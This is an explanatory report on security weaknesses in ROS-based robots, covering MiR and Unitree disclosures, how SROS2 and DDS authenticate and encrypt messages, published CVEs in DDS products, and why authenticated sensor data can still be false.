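Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) gave that confirmation in *PSA-004* (2021), first published in May, eleven months after the disclosure. Anyone who used the robot's wired connections or joined the robot's own Wi-Fi network could reach the ROS master and a web bridge without authentication. MiR put a firewall in front of the master in software version 2.10.2.1, and the bridge requires authentication from version 3. These fixes restrict outside access to ROS, but the advisory does not mention authentication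 between nodes.

MiR's advisory, last revised in September 2025, still lists every version of the robot software as affected. MiR warns that an attacker on the customer's Wi-Fi could still gain access to the bridge, and tells customers to keep that network secure. A hospital that followed this advice would be relying partly on its Wi-Fi password to keep the robot safe. The same advisory also states that the ROS interfaces were not exposed to the customer's wireless network, which is hard to reconcile with the warning.

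The emergency stop runs on a separate safety controller, and MiR stated that the open ROS interfaces did not affect it. However, CISA lists another flaw in which robots shipped before June 2020 had default passwords on that controller. An attacker on the robot's internal network could have used them to disable the emergency stop. MiR instructs customers to change default credentials during setup. Another MiR advisory, *PSA-010* (2021), is titled "Insecure Defaults for Robots" and concerns operating system settings, which MiR corrected in version 2.8.3.

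### Unitree's humanoid and four-legged robots

Unlike MiR's ROS 1 robots, newer robots built on DDS have a security standard available, but they do not always use it.

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) examined the G1, a ROS 2-compatible humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. Its internal programs exchanged unencrypted messages over DDS, so anyone on the same part of the local network could passively read the robot's microphone, camera, laser scanner and joint data.

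The robot also sent status reports to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its user. The reports the researchers captured contained battery, joint and software data. The researchers could not confirm that the robot sent sound or images.

In the same paper, the three researchers called the G1's security the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics. Their supporting table lists the robot as having no secrets built into its software, but they also report that every unit had the same encryption keys, so the comparison is not very reliable. If the comparison is even roughly right, unencrypted internal messages are probably common in commercial robots.

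Two of the three, Makris and Finisterre, had separately found a flaw in the Bluetooth feature that owners use to connect a Unitree robot to Wi-Fi. The flaw let a person within Bluetooth range take complete control of the robot, and it did not depend on DDS. The NVD record, *CVE-2025-35027*, lists four affected models that share the same firmware: the G1 and H1 humanoids and the four-legged Go2 and B2.

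According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the pair contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped answering in July. They published their findings on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

Unitree had already faced complaints about remote access to an older model, the Go1. In a statement that appears in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, the company acknowledged a vulnerability but denied installing a deliberate back door. It blamed hackers who had obtained a management key for an outside company's cloud service.

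In February 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) recorded a missing check in DDS itself. Several versions of the Go2's firmware had no DDS authentication or authorisation on a topic through which the robot accepts programs, so an unauthenticated person on the same network could put their own code on the robot. Encryption alone would not have prevented this.

Another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, reported two more sets of flaws in the G1 to Unitree in 2026. One involved a bridge into DDS that required no authentication. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists this problem in firmware up to version 1.5.2 of the G1's EDU edition. The other set let someone within Bluetooth range take over the robot, and a compromised G1 could then do the same to another nearby. Laflamme tested this on two robots in one room, so it is unknown how far the attack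 would spread among dozens of robots in a warehouse.

Unitree responded better this time. Paganini (2026) reports in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that the company added a missing ownership check to its cloud service within about two months, paid Laflamme $5,000 and worked with him in a way he called close to ideal. The fix stopped strangers from using the service to unlock robots they did not own.

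The flaws in the robot's own software take longer to fix, because each robot needs new firmware. When Laflamme published his findings on 27 August, there was still no confirmed firmware fix, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

Unitree's robots may not be less secure than its competitors'. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that security researchers concentrate on them mainly because they are available and affordable. The G1 that Laflamme studied costs about $20,000, which a small research group can afford.

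*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) compares six commercial four-legged robots. It notes that Boston Dynamics' Spot uses cryptographic keys specific to each robot, while Unitree's models have had credentials that worked across a whole fleet. The comparison relies on public documents and disclosed flaws, so a robot that few outsiders have examined may look safer than it is.

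## What does SROS2 protect, and what flaws have been found?

SROS2 controls which programs may join a ROS 2 system and which topics each may use, and it encrypts their messages. On the cube-pushing robot, it would stop a stranger's laptop from sending commands to the arm. It offers much less protection against a program that already has valid credentials, and it leaves the first discovery messages open to anyone on the network.

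Since 2019, researchers have reported dozens of flaws in SROS2 and in the DDS software underneath it. Vendors have fixed most of the programming errors, but some design weaknesses remain. For example, it is hard to revoke a permission from a robot that doesn't cooperate.

### How a node proves its identity

The administrator first sets up a certificate authority (CA), which in SROS2 is a pair of cryptographic keys. The administrator signs documents with the private key, and nodes check the signatures with the public key. ROS 2's *Understanding the security keystore* notes that all nodes depend on this authority, possibly across a fleet of robots. Anyone who obtained the private key could create new identities with any permissions, so administrators should keep it off the robots.

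SROS2 then creates enclaves, each of which holds the identity, keys and permissions of one or more ROS 2 processes. Fazzari lists six files for each enclave. Three establish identity: the enclave's private key, a certificate that links its public key to its name, and the certificate of the CA that signed it. The others are a governance file, a permissions file and the certificate of the authority that signed both. DDS allows a separate authority for permissions, but the ROS 2 tutorial uses the same CA for identity and permissions.

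When the camera and policy processes first connect, each checks that the CA signed the other's certificate. Certificates are public, so an intruder could copy one. Each process therefore also sends the other a challenge that only the holder of the matching private key can answer. *SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022) explains that the two then agree on a shared secret that an eavesdropper cannot work out.

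This procedure identifies a participant by its private key, regardless of which machine it runs on. If somebody copies the policy node's private key to a laptop, the laptop can join the system as the policy node.

### What each node may do

The governance file sets rules for the whole system. The version that SROS2 generates refuses participants that cannot authenticate themselves, checks permissions when a participant tries to use a topic, and encrypts the contents of every topic. (A participant is a program's connection to a DDS network. ROS 2 normally creates one for each process.)

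The permissions file lists the topics that one enclave may use. Developers write these rules in ROS terms, using the policy format in White and Fazzari's *ROS 2 Access Control Policies* (2019), and SROS2 translates them into DDS permissions. The name in the file must match the name in the enclave's certificate (OpenDDS, *DDS Security*), so the camera driver cannot present the policy node's permissions as its own.

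The cube-pushing arm would need these permissions:

| Node | May read | May publish |
|---|---|---|
| Camera driver | Nothing | Camera images |
| Joint sensor driver | Nothing | Joint positions |
| Policy node | Camera images and joint positions | Arm commands |
| Motor controller | Arm commands | Nothing |

Each node also needs a few standard topics, which developers can add from a shared template.

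With these rules, an attacker who took over the camera driver could publish false images but could not command the motors directly. The policy node would be a better target because it is allowed to publish any arm command. Permissions apply to topics, not to the values inside messages, so an administrator cannot use them to set a speed limit.

The separation between nodes also depends on how the administrator divides them into enclaves. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mention that one enclave could cover a whole robot or a whole network. If all four nodes on the arm shared an enclave, the camera driver would have permission to publish arm commands, because the policy node needs that permission. The team would still block outsiders but would lose the protection between its own nodes.

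Writing the rules by hand is tedious, so SROS2 can draft a policy from a running system. The tool records what the programs are doing, which may differ from what they should be doing, so someone who knows the robot has to review the draft. If a developer has left a test script running that publishes arm commands, the draft will permit it. A recovery program that starts only after a collision will probably be missing from the draft, and access control may then block it when the robot needs it.

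Getting the files onto the robots is another job for the administrator. In 2022, SROS2 had no special tool for distributing them securely.

### How SROS2 protects messages

After authentication, participants encrypt their messages with AES-GCM, a standard method that also attaches a code for detecting changes. If someone alters a camera image on its way to the policy node, the code no longer matches and the receiver rejects the message.

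Ryu, Lee and Park, in *Vulnerability Analysis of Cross-Layer Attacks on ROS 2*, examined SROS2 on ROS 2 Humble, released in 2022, with traffic passing through an attacker's computer on the same network. Without SROS2, the attacker could read and change all the messages. SROS2 prevented both, but the timing of the packets still revealed something about the robot's activity.

SROS2 did not stop the attacker from delaying or dropping packets, and the nodes continued to treat the connection as normal. A motor controller with a deadline setting would detect that commands had stopped arriving, but could not identify the cause.

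### The missing security log

The DDS security standard defines five types of plugin, which are replaceable modules that each handle one security task. ROS 2 uses three of them, for authentication, access control and cryptography. The other two log security events and attach labels to data, which is called data tagging. Fazzari explains that the standard does not require vendors to provide these two, so not every DDS product has them.

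Suppose the arm hits a shelf and the team suspects that someone used the policy node's credentials from another computer. ROS 2's ordinary logs contain what the programmers chose to record, such as a message that the motors started. A security log could show which identities joined the system and which requests access control refused. According to *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, by Deng, Xu and colleagues, it is difficult to identify the culprit after a failure without such a log.

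A log would also be useful before anything goes wrong, because it could alert an administrator when, for example, a camera driver suddenly tries to publish arm commands, which means the driver is either misconfigured or compromised. The ROS2 Security Working Group (2019) discussed connecting the DDS logging plugin to a protected topic that would report permission problems. The group saw little overlap with ROS 2's existing logs and thought the reports could help administrators improve their policies. The design document, last revised in July 2020, still leaves logging out.

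### Permissions that are hard to withdraw

In a study presented in 2022, Deng and colleagues searched systematically for flaws in SROS2. They used a model checker, a program that explores the states a simplified model can reach and reports any that break a stated rule.

ROS 2 has more than 500,000 lines of code, too many to model in full. The researchers mapped the functions involved in communication, removed the ones that only handled errors, and narrowed the rest down to 23. They then modelled a sample project with two nodes and two topics and checked it against six requirements. One requirement was that a node's actual right to publish on a topic must always match the right the system's owner had granted.

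Using this method, the team found four vulnerabilities in all three ROS 2 releases they examined. It could have missed others, because they designed it to report only real violations, not to find every one.

Two of the four flaws involve revoking permissions. When an administrator changes an enclave's permissions, SROS2 replaces the old file with a new one, but the CA's signature on the old file remains valid, so a robot that has kept a copy can continue to use it.

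The other problem is that DDS applies permissions only when a participant starts. If an administrator revokes an old cube-pushing policy's permission to send arm commands while the policy is running, the policy can keep sending them until someone restarts it.

To exploit either flaw, an attacker must already control a robot inside the system. Deng and colleagues consider this realistic because developers share ROS packages without a security check, and because cloud services can connect robots from different owners. The risk is much lower for a single robot arm in a locked laboratory.

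The team tested the consequences with SROS2 switched on. In a simulated airport, a cleaning robot should have lost access to an area's automatic doors when it moved to the next area. Instead, it kept access to the doors in every area it had cleaned and could close them in front of other robots. On a simulated campus, a delivery robot kept the right to report positions on a topic that now belonged to another robot. The central controller planned a route from a false position, and the other robot hit an obstacle.

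The researchers repeated the tests with three real Turtlebots. False positions made a robot crash into walls and other robots when its own obstacle avoidance was off. With obstacle avoidance on, the robot stopped, because the controller's commands conflicted with what its sensors detected.

To deal with old permissions, ROS 2 uses certificate revocation, which lets an administrator list certificates that nodes should no longer accept. Canonical's *ROS 2 Humble security* reports that SROS2 gained support for these lists in the Humble release. When Deng and colleagues published their study, ROS 2 had a documented manual procedure but no complete, automatic solution.

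Revocation also depends on the DDS software checking the lists correctly. In December 2025, Halo Security's *NVD disclosure day* (2025) listed a critical flaw in how Fast DDS, ROS 2's default middleware, validates revocation (CVE-2025-67108).

The problem with programs that are already running is harder to solve. In *Security vulnerabilities due to the lack of revocation and validation processes* (victomteng1997, 2021), a discussion on SROS2's issue tracker, a maintainer agreed with the report about old permissions but found the other report unclear. The maintainer asked whether it assumed that an attacker had already compromised a node, and described such cases as "not the lowest hanging fruit" in security. The person who reported the flaws acknowledged that a forced restart would solve the problem in a closed environment, but someone else's malicious robot may refuse to restart.

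Deng and colleagues proposed encrypting each message for a list of permitted recipients, who would also check the sender against a list. They repeated their physical tests with this scheme, and the attacks on permissions no longer worked. The scheme does not stop an insider from flooding the system with messages.

RTI, which sells the Connext version of DDS, added certificate renewal and revocation for running systems in version 7.3.0. Its *Release Notes* for version 7.6.0 announce that Connext now enforces the expiry of permissions. Short-lived permissions limit how long a node can keep using a right after it is withdrawn, but the administrator has to keep renewing the permissions of every legitimate node.

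### Weaknesses in discovery

Ryu and colleagues point out that participants have no shared key before they authenticate each other, so each announces its identifier and network address in plain text. SROS2's governance file specifies encrypted discovery, but the encryption can begin only after authentication.

Anyone on the network can therefore learn that robots are present and where to reach them. This helps an intruder choose a target but does not let them command the arm.

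Maggi and colleagues describe a 2019 study that found participants exchange some security settings in plain text while they authenticate each other. An outsider could identify the nodes and reconstruct the network's layout just by listening. The flaw (CVE-2019-15135) came from the DDS security standard, then at version 1.1, so it affected every product that followed the standard. A pre-shared key, which the administrator installs in advance, could protect these early messages. RTI offers such keys, and its 7.6.0 release follows version 1.2 of the standard.

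Maggi and colleagues reported another weakness in the standard in 2021. DDS participants have to answer discovery messages, and senders can easily fake their address, so an attacker can make participants send unwanted traffic to someone else. Because the replies are larger than the original message, the traffic grew about twofold with Connext, tenfold with Fast DDS and 33-fold with another product, CoreDX, in the team's test.

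Attackers can amplify traffic 10,000-fold or more through some other internet services, so DDS is a poor choice for attacking a website. A robot's internal network, however, has much less capacity. The vendors of the four affected products reduced the problem, but the researchers concluded that fully solving it would require changes to the RTPS protocol. DDS Security does not protect these messages.

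*Abusing DDS Discovery* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that discovery can slow a robot down even without faked addresses. The researchers noticed that an ordinary ROS 2 diagnostic command disturbed the timing of other programs, because it briefly creates a node and every existing participant has to process the announcement. They then tested what happened when hostile programs repeatedly created and removed nodes.

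The tests used ROS 2 Humble on a small computer of the kind found in robots. With Fast DDS and a fairly busy processor, a task that normally took 35 milliseconds took more than 250 when five hostile programs were running. In object-tracking software for a drone, three such programs raised the delay from 60 to more than 140 milliseconds. The delays also occurred with Cyclone DDS, an alternative to Fast DDS, which suggests that the cause is discovery itself.

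SROS2 keeps out an attacker without credentials, but it made the delay from an attack longer once the attacker was inside. With two hostile programs running and Cyclone DDS as the middleware, the delay was 193 milliseconds with SROS2 and 63 without it. Some of this difference would exist without an attack, because encryption takes time, but each new node also adds cryptographic work. When the attack came from another computer, Xu and colleagues measured an extra delay of 15 to 20 milliseconds. Even that can make a command arrive a full cycle late if a controller updates 30 to 50 times a second.

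A monitoring script that runs a diagnostic command every few seconds could trigger the same weakness by accident, because it would create the same kind of traffic, though much less of it.

### Leaks from default settings

In 2019, researchers reported two leaks of information about ROS 2 nodes (CVE-2019-19625 and CVE-2019-19627). Deng and colleagues trace the leaks to a default setting in SROS2 that signs packets without encrypting them as a whole. The signature prevents changes, but an eavesdropper can still see which participants are communicating.

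The camera images inside those packets can still be secret, because the governance file has a separate setting for the contents of topics. But the leak can still matter. In a simulated clinic, Deng and colleagues used it to record the other robots' locations every minute. They could tell that one was patrolling between nurses' rooms and another was guiding people from the counter to the waiting area.

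ROS 2 contributors wrote patches, but according to Deng and colleagues, the project had not merged them into its main version by 2022. The default governance file that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published that year encrypts discovery data and topic contents but signs the outer packets without encrypting them. An administrator can change this setting and re-sign the file without waiting for new software.

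The last of the four vulnerabilities that Deng and colleagues found came from sample permissions files in official ROS 2 projects. Permissions files are signed but not encrypted, so any robot can read its own copy. Many of the samples also listed other nodes' permissions, so a compromised robot could learn which topics the rest of the system used. Developers can avoid this by giving each enclave a file with only its own permissions.

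### Errors in DDS software

The 2021 study by Maggi and colleagues produced 13 CVE entries. Four covered the discovery weakness in different products. The other nine covered programming errors that the team found by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs until it fails.

Five of the nine vulnerabilities involved malformed network packets, most of which could crash the receiving program. The remaining four involved malformed configuration files, so an attacker would first have to get such a file onto a developer's or integrator's computer. Fixes appeared in OpenDDS 3.18.1, Connext 6.1.0 and Cyclone DDS 0.8.1. Maggi and colleagues wrote that vendors had patched or mitigated the vulnerabilities, but they marked two in GurumDDS, a Korean product, as unpatched.

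As a result of the study, all three open-source DDS products it covered had been added by November 2021 to OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzz-tests open-source software.

A more serious flaw for SROS2 involved signatures on permissions files. The software should accept a permissions file only if the permissions authority itself signed it, but some DDS products could also accept files from other signers whose certificates traced back to that authority. A participant with a valid certificate could then gain permissions that the administrator had never approved. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-24011 Detail*, this could result in full control of the secured DDS system.

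The flaw has a separate CVE number for each of the three products it affected. CVE-2023-24010 covers Fast DDS, CVE-2023-24011 covers Cyclone DDS (CIRCL, *CVE-2023-24011*), and CVE-2023-24012 covers OpenDDS. Alias Robotics' *Data Distribution Service (DDS) Chain of Trust (CoT) violation in Open DDS* (2023) credits five people with finding the flaw in December 2022. It recommends that the software accept only the permissions authority as a signer and ignore any certificates that come with the file.

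The official records came out much later. Tenable's *CVE-2023-24011* (2025) gives a publication date of January 2025, two years after the discovery.

In a related flaw, Fast DDS did not check the expiry date of the permissions authority's own certificate, so it accepted files from an authority whose certificate had expired. NVD's *CVE-2025-24807 Detail* rates the impact as low and lists fixes in several versions, including 2.6.10 and 3.2.0.

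Other flaws let an attacker crash Fast DDS. Debian's *CVE-2023-42459* describes one from 2023 in which a malformed message sent to a discovery address could remotely crash any Fast DDS process. More followed in February 2026, and some affected only systems with DDS Security switched on. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62599* (2026) describes a modified discovery message that made the program run out of memory while reading security data. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Fast DDS* lists a similar flaw that also required DDS Security. A third, in GCVE (2026), was in the code that reads authentication and key-exchange messages.

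Security features add code, and some of that code must process messages before authenticating their senders. These flaws could stop a robot but, unlike the faulty signature check, they did not give an attacker new permissions. Turning SROS2 off to avoid them would be a mistake, because anyone on the network could then publish arm commands. It would not prevent all the crashes either, because the flaw in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64438* (2026) could be exploited without authentication.

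The newest of these records, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-22590* (September 2026), describes a flaw in Fast DDS's Discovery Server, an optional central program that helps participants find one another. A malformed message could make the server read beyond the intended data and disclose parts of its memory.

### How serious are these flaws, and who must fix them?

Robotics 24/7 reported that Alias Robotics, when it announced the 13 flaws from the 2021 study, claimed more than 650 devices worldwide were vulnerable. That figure is close to the 643 hosts that responded to the study's internet scan. Maggi and colleagues could confirm outdated DDS software on only 68 of those hosts, although many did not reveal their version.

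Open Robotics, the nonprofit that then maintained ROS, replied that most or all of the issues had fixes and that nobody had documented an attack using them. It also divided the 13 by product:

| DDS product | Flaws | Open Robotics' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclone DDS | 2 | Patched |
| Fast DDS | 1 | Users can follow specific advice on flooding attacks |
| OpenDDS | 3 | ROS 2 does not support this product |
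| GurumDDS | 3 | Only community support, and few users |
| Connext DDS | 4 | Proprietary, so the ROS community cannot fix it |

This list differs slightly from the one in the study, which has two flaws for GurumDDS and one for CoreDX.

Katherine Scott of Open Robotics said the organisation did not understand why Alias had issued a press release about problems vendors had already addressed. She added that the flaws were in individual vendors' products, not in ROS's core libraries or the DDS specification.

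Open Robotics was largely right about the practical risk. A user with the default middleware faced only one of the 13 flaws, and it involved unwanted traffic rather than control of the robot. But Scott's description of the specification does not fit the four discovery flaws. Four vendors had the same problem because they all implemented the same standard, and none could fully fix it alone.

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of Alias replied that Open Robotics had never contacted the company and that several flaws still worked against the development version of ROS 2. He also said some proposed fixes did not solve the problem. The study found that the protocol needed to change, which supports part of his argument.

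Because responsibility is divided, robot owners may have to wait for two companies to fix a flaw. If Fast DDS has an error, its developer eProsima has to correct the code, and the robot's manufacturer may then have to test and distribute an update. Maggi and colleagues warn that companies easily lose track of DDS because it is buried deep in their products. They also found that one DDS developer had left its software build system open to the internet with default login details. The developer never answered their warnings but secured the system a few months later.

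Severity scores do not always help owners decide what to fix first. cve.yack.one's *Eprosima* lists one of the February 2026 crashes at 7.5 out of 10 ("high") under version 3 of the standard scoring system and 1.7 ("low") under version 4. The lower score may be reasonable for a robot that stops safely when its software crashes, but not for a drone in flight.

A Cyclone DDS flaw from December 2025 has the maximum severity score of 10. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67109* (2025), an attacker could bypass certificate checks and run commands with system privileges. The more detailed advisory, *CVE-2025-67109*, explains that Cyclone DDS relies on the computer's clock to decide whether a certificate has expired. The maximum score looks too high, because an attacker would need to change the clock, which usually requires considerable control over the computer already.

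Some CVE entries may not describe a real flaw. Tenable's *CVE-2024-29450* covers alleged access-control problems in ROS 2 Humble, but several third parties dispute it because they saw no reasonable evidence of a vulnerability.

### What remains in current releases

The remaining problems need different remedies, depending on whether they come from the design, the configuration or one vendor's code.

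| Problem | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Participants announce themselves in plain text | DDS design | Present even with SROS2 on |
| Participants answer discovery messages with faked addresses | DDS design | Vendors reduced the effect; a full fix needs a change to RTPS |
| An insider can slow the robot through discovery | DDS design | Demonstrated on ROS 2 Humble in 2026 |
| Old permissions files keep a valid signature | SROS2 design | Administrators can revoke certificates |
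| Running programs keep withdrawn permissions | SROS2 design | Requires a restart |
| Outer packets have a signature but no encryption | Configuration | Administrators can change the governance file |
| Some products accept permissions from the wrong signer | Vendor code | No confirmed fix for Fast DDS |
| Malformed messages crash Fast DDS or expose its memory | Vendor code | Fixed in versions 2.6.12, 3.3.1 and 3.4.2 |
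| Cyclone DDS can accept expired certificates | Vendor code | Fixed in version 0.10.5 |

The faulty signature check is the most worrying entry because it undermines access control in ROS 2's default middleware. Debian's *CVE-2023-24010* lists Fast DDS as vulnerable in every Debian release, including version 3.3.0 in the development branch, yet calls the issue minor. Listing every release as vulnerable may overstate the problem, since Debian had no clear information from the developers. In the bug report, Salvatore was unsure whether they had acted on the flaw or intended to. A team that relies on SROS2 to separate its nodes should ask eProsima whether the flaw has been fixed.

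Owners of older robots also need to check their Fast DDS version. Ryu and colleagues ran their Humble tests with version 2.6.9. A robot with that version would lack the 2026 fixes, even if its SROS2 settings were perfect.

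## Why can an authenticated message still be false?

SROS2 can verify that an image came from the cube-pushing robot's camera node and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the cube is where the image shows it. SROS2 still delivers the message as valid if the camera has moved, a programmer has confused two units, or someone has tampered with the node's software.

### Five properties of a message

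| Property | Question about a camera image | Does SROS2 establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Did the camera node send it? | Yes, with a gap in the default mode |
| Integrity | Did anyone change it on the way? | Yes |
| Permission | May the camera node publish images? | Yes |
| Freshness | Does it show the table as it is now? | No |
| Truth | Does it show the table correctly? | No |

SROS2 takes its aims from the DDS security standard. *Data Distribution and Redistribution* (Lauser, Müller and colleagues, 2025) lists them as confidentiality, integrity, proof of where messages and data came from, and authentication and authorisation of everyone who reads or writes data. An optional aim is proof that a participant sent or received particular data. The list does not include the freshness or truth of the data.

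An authenticated message may not come from its apparent sender. In the basic protection modes, which SROS2's default governance file uses, a sender and its receivers share a message key, so a receiver could pass off its own messages as the sender's. If a logging node also subscribes to the camera images, the policy node can verify only that an image came from the camera node or the logger. The standard has two stricter modes that authenticate the individual sender, but an administrator has to select them.

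Lauser and colleagues analysed the standard with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols mathematically, and found that a receiver could accept a genuine old message a second time. They confirmed this on OpenDDS, which ROS 2 does not support, so their test does not show that a ROS 2 robot would accept such a message.

Messages can also carry stale data without an attacker. Suppose the camera driver freezes and keeps publishing its last image with a new timestamp. Each message arrives promptly from the right node, but the policy receives an image of the table as it was a minute ago.

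SROS2 checks the bytes of a message after the node has written them, but doesn't compare the reading with the physical world. A message with a wrong reading can therefore carry a valid signature. If a driver reports the cube at 40 centimetres instead of 4, SROS2 can't detect the error because it has no independent measurement of the cube's position.

The integrity promised in ROS 2's security documentation for "data being sent" means only protection against changes. A false reading that arrives unchanged still has integrity in this sense.

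### Mistakes in ordinary robot code

A programming mistake will probably affect most robots long before an attacker does. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined faults that arise between components rather than within one. The team at Sun Yat-sen University chose ten active ROS projects, including widely used software for navigation, robot arms and drones. They identified 364 interaction bugs among 1,402 closed bug reports by keyword search and manual checks, then analysed a random sample of 121.

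| Where the interaction failed | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Between programs inside the ROS system | 83 | A camera driver left out one dimension of the box around a detected object |
| Between software and hardware | 18 | A steering controller treated a position command as a velocity |
| Between the robot and its surroundings | 20 | Mismatched camera calibration made a flat floor look like a slope |

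Of the 83 bugs inside the ROS system, 30 involved configuration, such as two nodes using different names for the same topic. Another 30 involved the timing and management of running programs, 17 involved interface misuse, and the other six had various causes.

Interface misuse is the group most relevant to false messages. In 13 of its 17 cases, the sender did not follow the message's definition, for example by leaving a field empty or writing a timestamp in the wrong format. In the other four, the receiver made a wrong assumption about the data.

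The team could determine the effect of 86 of the 121 bugs. Of those, 27 crashed the robot's software and 16 gave the robot a false picture, seven of its own state and nine of its surroundings. The study may undercount the bugs that gave a false picture, because it included only bugs that developers had noticed, labelled and closed. A reading that is wrong by a few centimetres is easier to miss than a crash and may go unreported for years.

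The study has no separate category for wrong units. ROS has a convention for units, Open Robotics' *Standard Units of Measure and Coordinate Conventions*, which specifies metres, seconds and radians. The document describes inconsistency as "a common source of integration issues". Developers may depart from the convention if they justify and document their choice, and ROS 2 does not enforce it.

*Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* (2017) reports that an automated search of 213 open-source systems found inconsistent units in 11% of them. Robot developers in an initial survey considered the inconsistencies "problematic". In *SA4U*, Taylor, Aurand and colleagues cite studies of drone flight software in which unit errors made up more than 10% of bugs, and more than 30% of those errors caused crashes.

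However, not every inconsistency that a tool reports is a bug. In *Is it a Bug?*, Canelas, Tabor and colleagues inspected 180 unit mismatches that one such tool had flagged in ROS code. Only a minority were plain programming errors. Many were deliberate, because some standard calculations mix units. For example, code for a two-wheeled robot routinely combines forward speed in metres per second with turning speed in radians per second to calculate how fast each wheel should turn.

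Other mismatches were deliberate but risky. In one case, a developer whose robot moved only on a flat floor did not need the height field in a position message, so they used it to send the robot's heading. This works as long as everyone knows about it. But if a colleague later adds a node that reads the field as height, a heading of 1.5 radians becomes a height of 1.5 metres. The message has an authorised sender, the correct type and the value the developer intended, but the receiver still gets a false height.

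Canelas and colleagues also found data sent in entirely the wrong type of message. One program subtracted two positions and put the resulting distance in a message meant for velocity. A receiver that followed the ROS convention would interpret a distance of half a metre as a speed of half a metre per second.

### Positions in the wrong frame

A position also depends on its coordinate frame, the origin and axes used to measure it. Under the ROS convention, a robot's body has x pointing forward and z pointing up, while a camera image has z pointing forward and y pointing down. If a developer forgets to convert between them, a cube 60 centimetres straight ahead of the camera will seem to be 60 centimetres above it.

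According to *PhysFrame* (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021), even a simple commercial robot may have up to 81 coordinate frames. To find an obstacle's position in a room, software has to convert from the camera's frame to the robot body's frame and then to the map's frame. ROS supplies tools for this, and messages have a field that names their frame, but the developer has to fill in the right name and apply the right conversions.

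Kate and colleagues built a program that infers the coordinate frame of each variable from the source code and reports inconsistencies. In 180 public ROS projects, it reported 190 inconsistencies, 154 of which were real. The team sent 52 to developers, who sent 18 replies and confirmed or fixed 15 of the problems.

One of the errors was in code that connected a mapping program to ROS. The code converted positions to the mapping program's axes but never converted the result back. SROS2 would still have protected the incorrect positions, because it has no information about which way the camera's axes point.

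### Software from other people

The team that owns a robot usually writes only part of the software behind each message. A camera node may consist of a manufacturer's driver, a downloaded image-processing package and a few lines of the team's own code. Many developers also use container images, which bundle a program with the other software it needs so it runs the same way on different computers.

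In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) collected usage figures for 4,429 ROS-related container images. The major verified publishers, including the ROS project itself, accounted for 89.8% of the 74.7 million downloads. About 4,400 images from other publishers accounted for the remaining 7.6 million.

That averages about 1,700 downloads for each of these images. The number of robots running them is unknown, because one automated system can download the same image many times.

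The team also examined 5,322 code repositories, which had 3,636 different owners. Only 76 were marked as official, and more than 2,000 had fewer than five stars, the bookmarks that users give to projects they like. Few outsiders may have read the code in those projects.

The survey by Shen and colleagues shows that robot developers rely on software from thousands of separate people, most of whom they cannot easily assess. The researchers state that their figures do not imply that any of the software is malicious. A little-known publisher may be a careful university laboratory.

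*Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems* (Sakib, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates on a small autonomous vehicle that a tampered package can undermine SROS2's keys. Shen and colleagues demonstrated on a Franka robot arm that SROS2 delivers data as valid even if someone falsified it before it entered SROS2.

SROS2's cryptography is designed to protect messages only after a node has handed them over, so the second result does not reveal a fault in it. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to the ROS 2 developers, who acknowledged them and discussed them at a project management meeting.

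### Signed packages

A publisher can sign a software package so that a robot's owner can check who released it and whether anyone has changed it since. Sakib and colleagues recommend signing packages and comparing each one's digital fingerprint against a trusted list. These checks would stop someone from replacing a genuine camera driver with an altered copy during delivery to the robot.

Signatures do not help if an intruder gets in before the publisher signs the package. In 2019, Open Robotics reported that someone had compromised the official ROS build farm, the group of servers that turns source code into installable packages. The organisation had to replace its signing key to restore trust in the packages.

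Reproducible builds, which Sakib and colleagues also recommend, reduce this risk. The same source code always compiles to an identical package, so independent people can compile it themselves and compare the results. This can reveal that a build server has added something, but not that the source already contained malicious code.

Signing does not prevent honest mistakes. If a publisher releases a driver that reports angles in degrees instead of radians, the signature will confirm that the robot received the driver as published, but the angles will still be in the wrong unit.

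### Process isolation

A team can also limit how much of the robot one bad package can affect. An operating system normally isolates each process's memory, and an administrator can restrict processes further by running each under its own user account. A downloaded plotting tool that runs separately from the camera driver is then much less able to change the driver's images.

SROS2 identities need to follow the same boundaries as process isolation, for example with a separate enclave for each process or user account, as ROS 2's design document on enclaves allows. If a plotting tool shares a camera driver's enclave, isolating the tool's process will not stop it from publishing camera images under the driver's identity.

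Isolation cannot separate a program from the components it needs. If the camera driver relies on a third-party library to decode images, that library handles every image before the driver publishes it. The team could move the decoding into another process, but the policy would still depend on the library's output.

### Signing at the sensor

Shen and colleagues propose moving the signature from the robot's main software to the sensor. A protected chip would sign each measurement as the sensor takes it and add a counter that only goes up. The receiver could then detect when software further along invents a measurement or reuses an old one. They did not evaluate this countermeasure.

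The counter puts measurements in order but does not show how old they are. If a network delays every image by two seconds, the numbers will still arrive in sequence. A signed timestamp would solve this if the sensor and the receiver had synchronized clocks. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026), which models a robot controlled by a large language model, identifies the lack of both signed timestamps and authentication for individual camera frames as a weakness.

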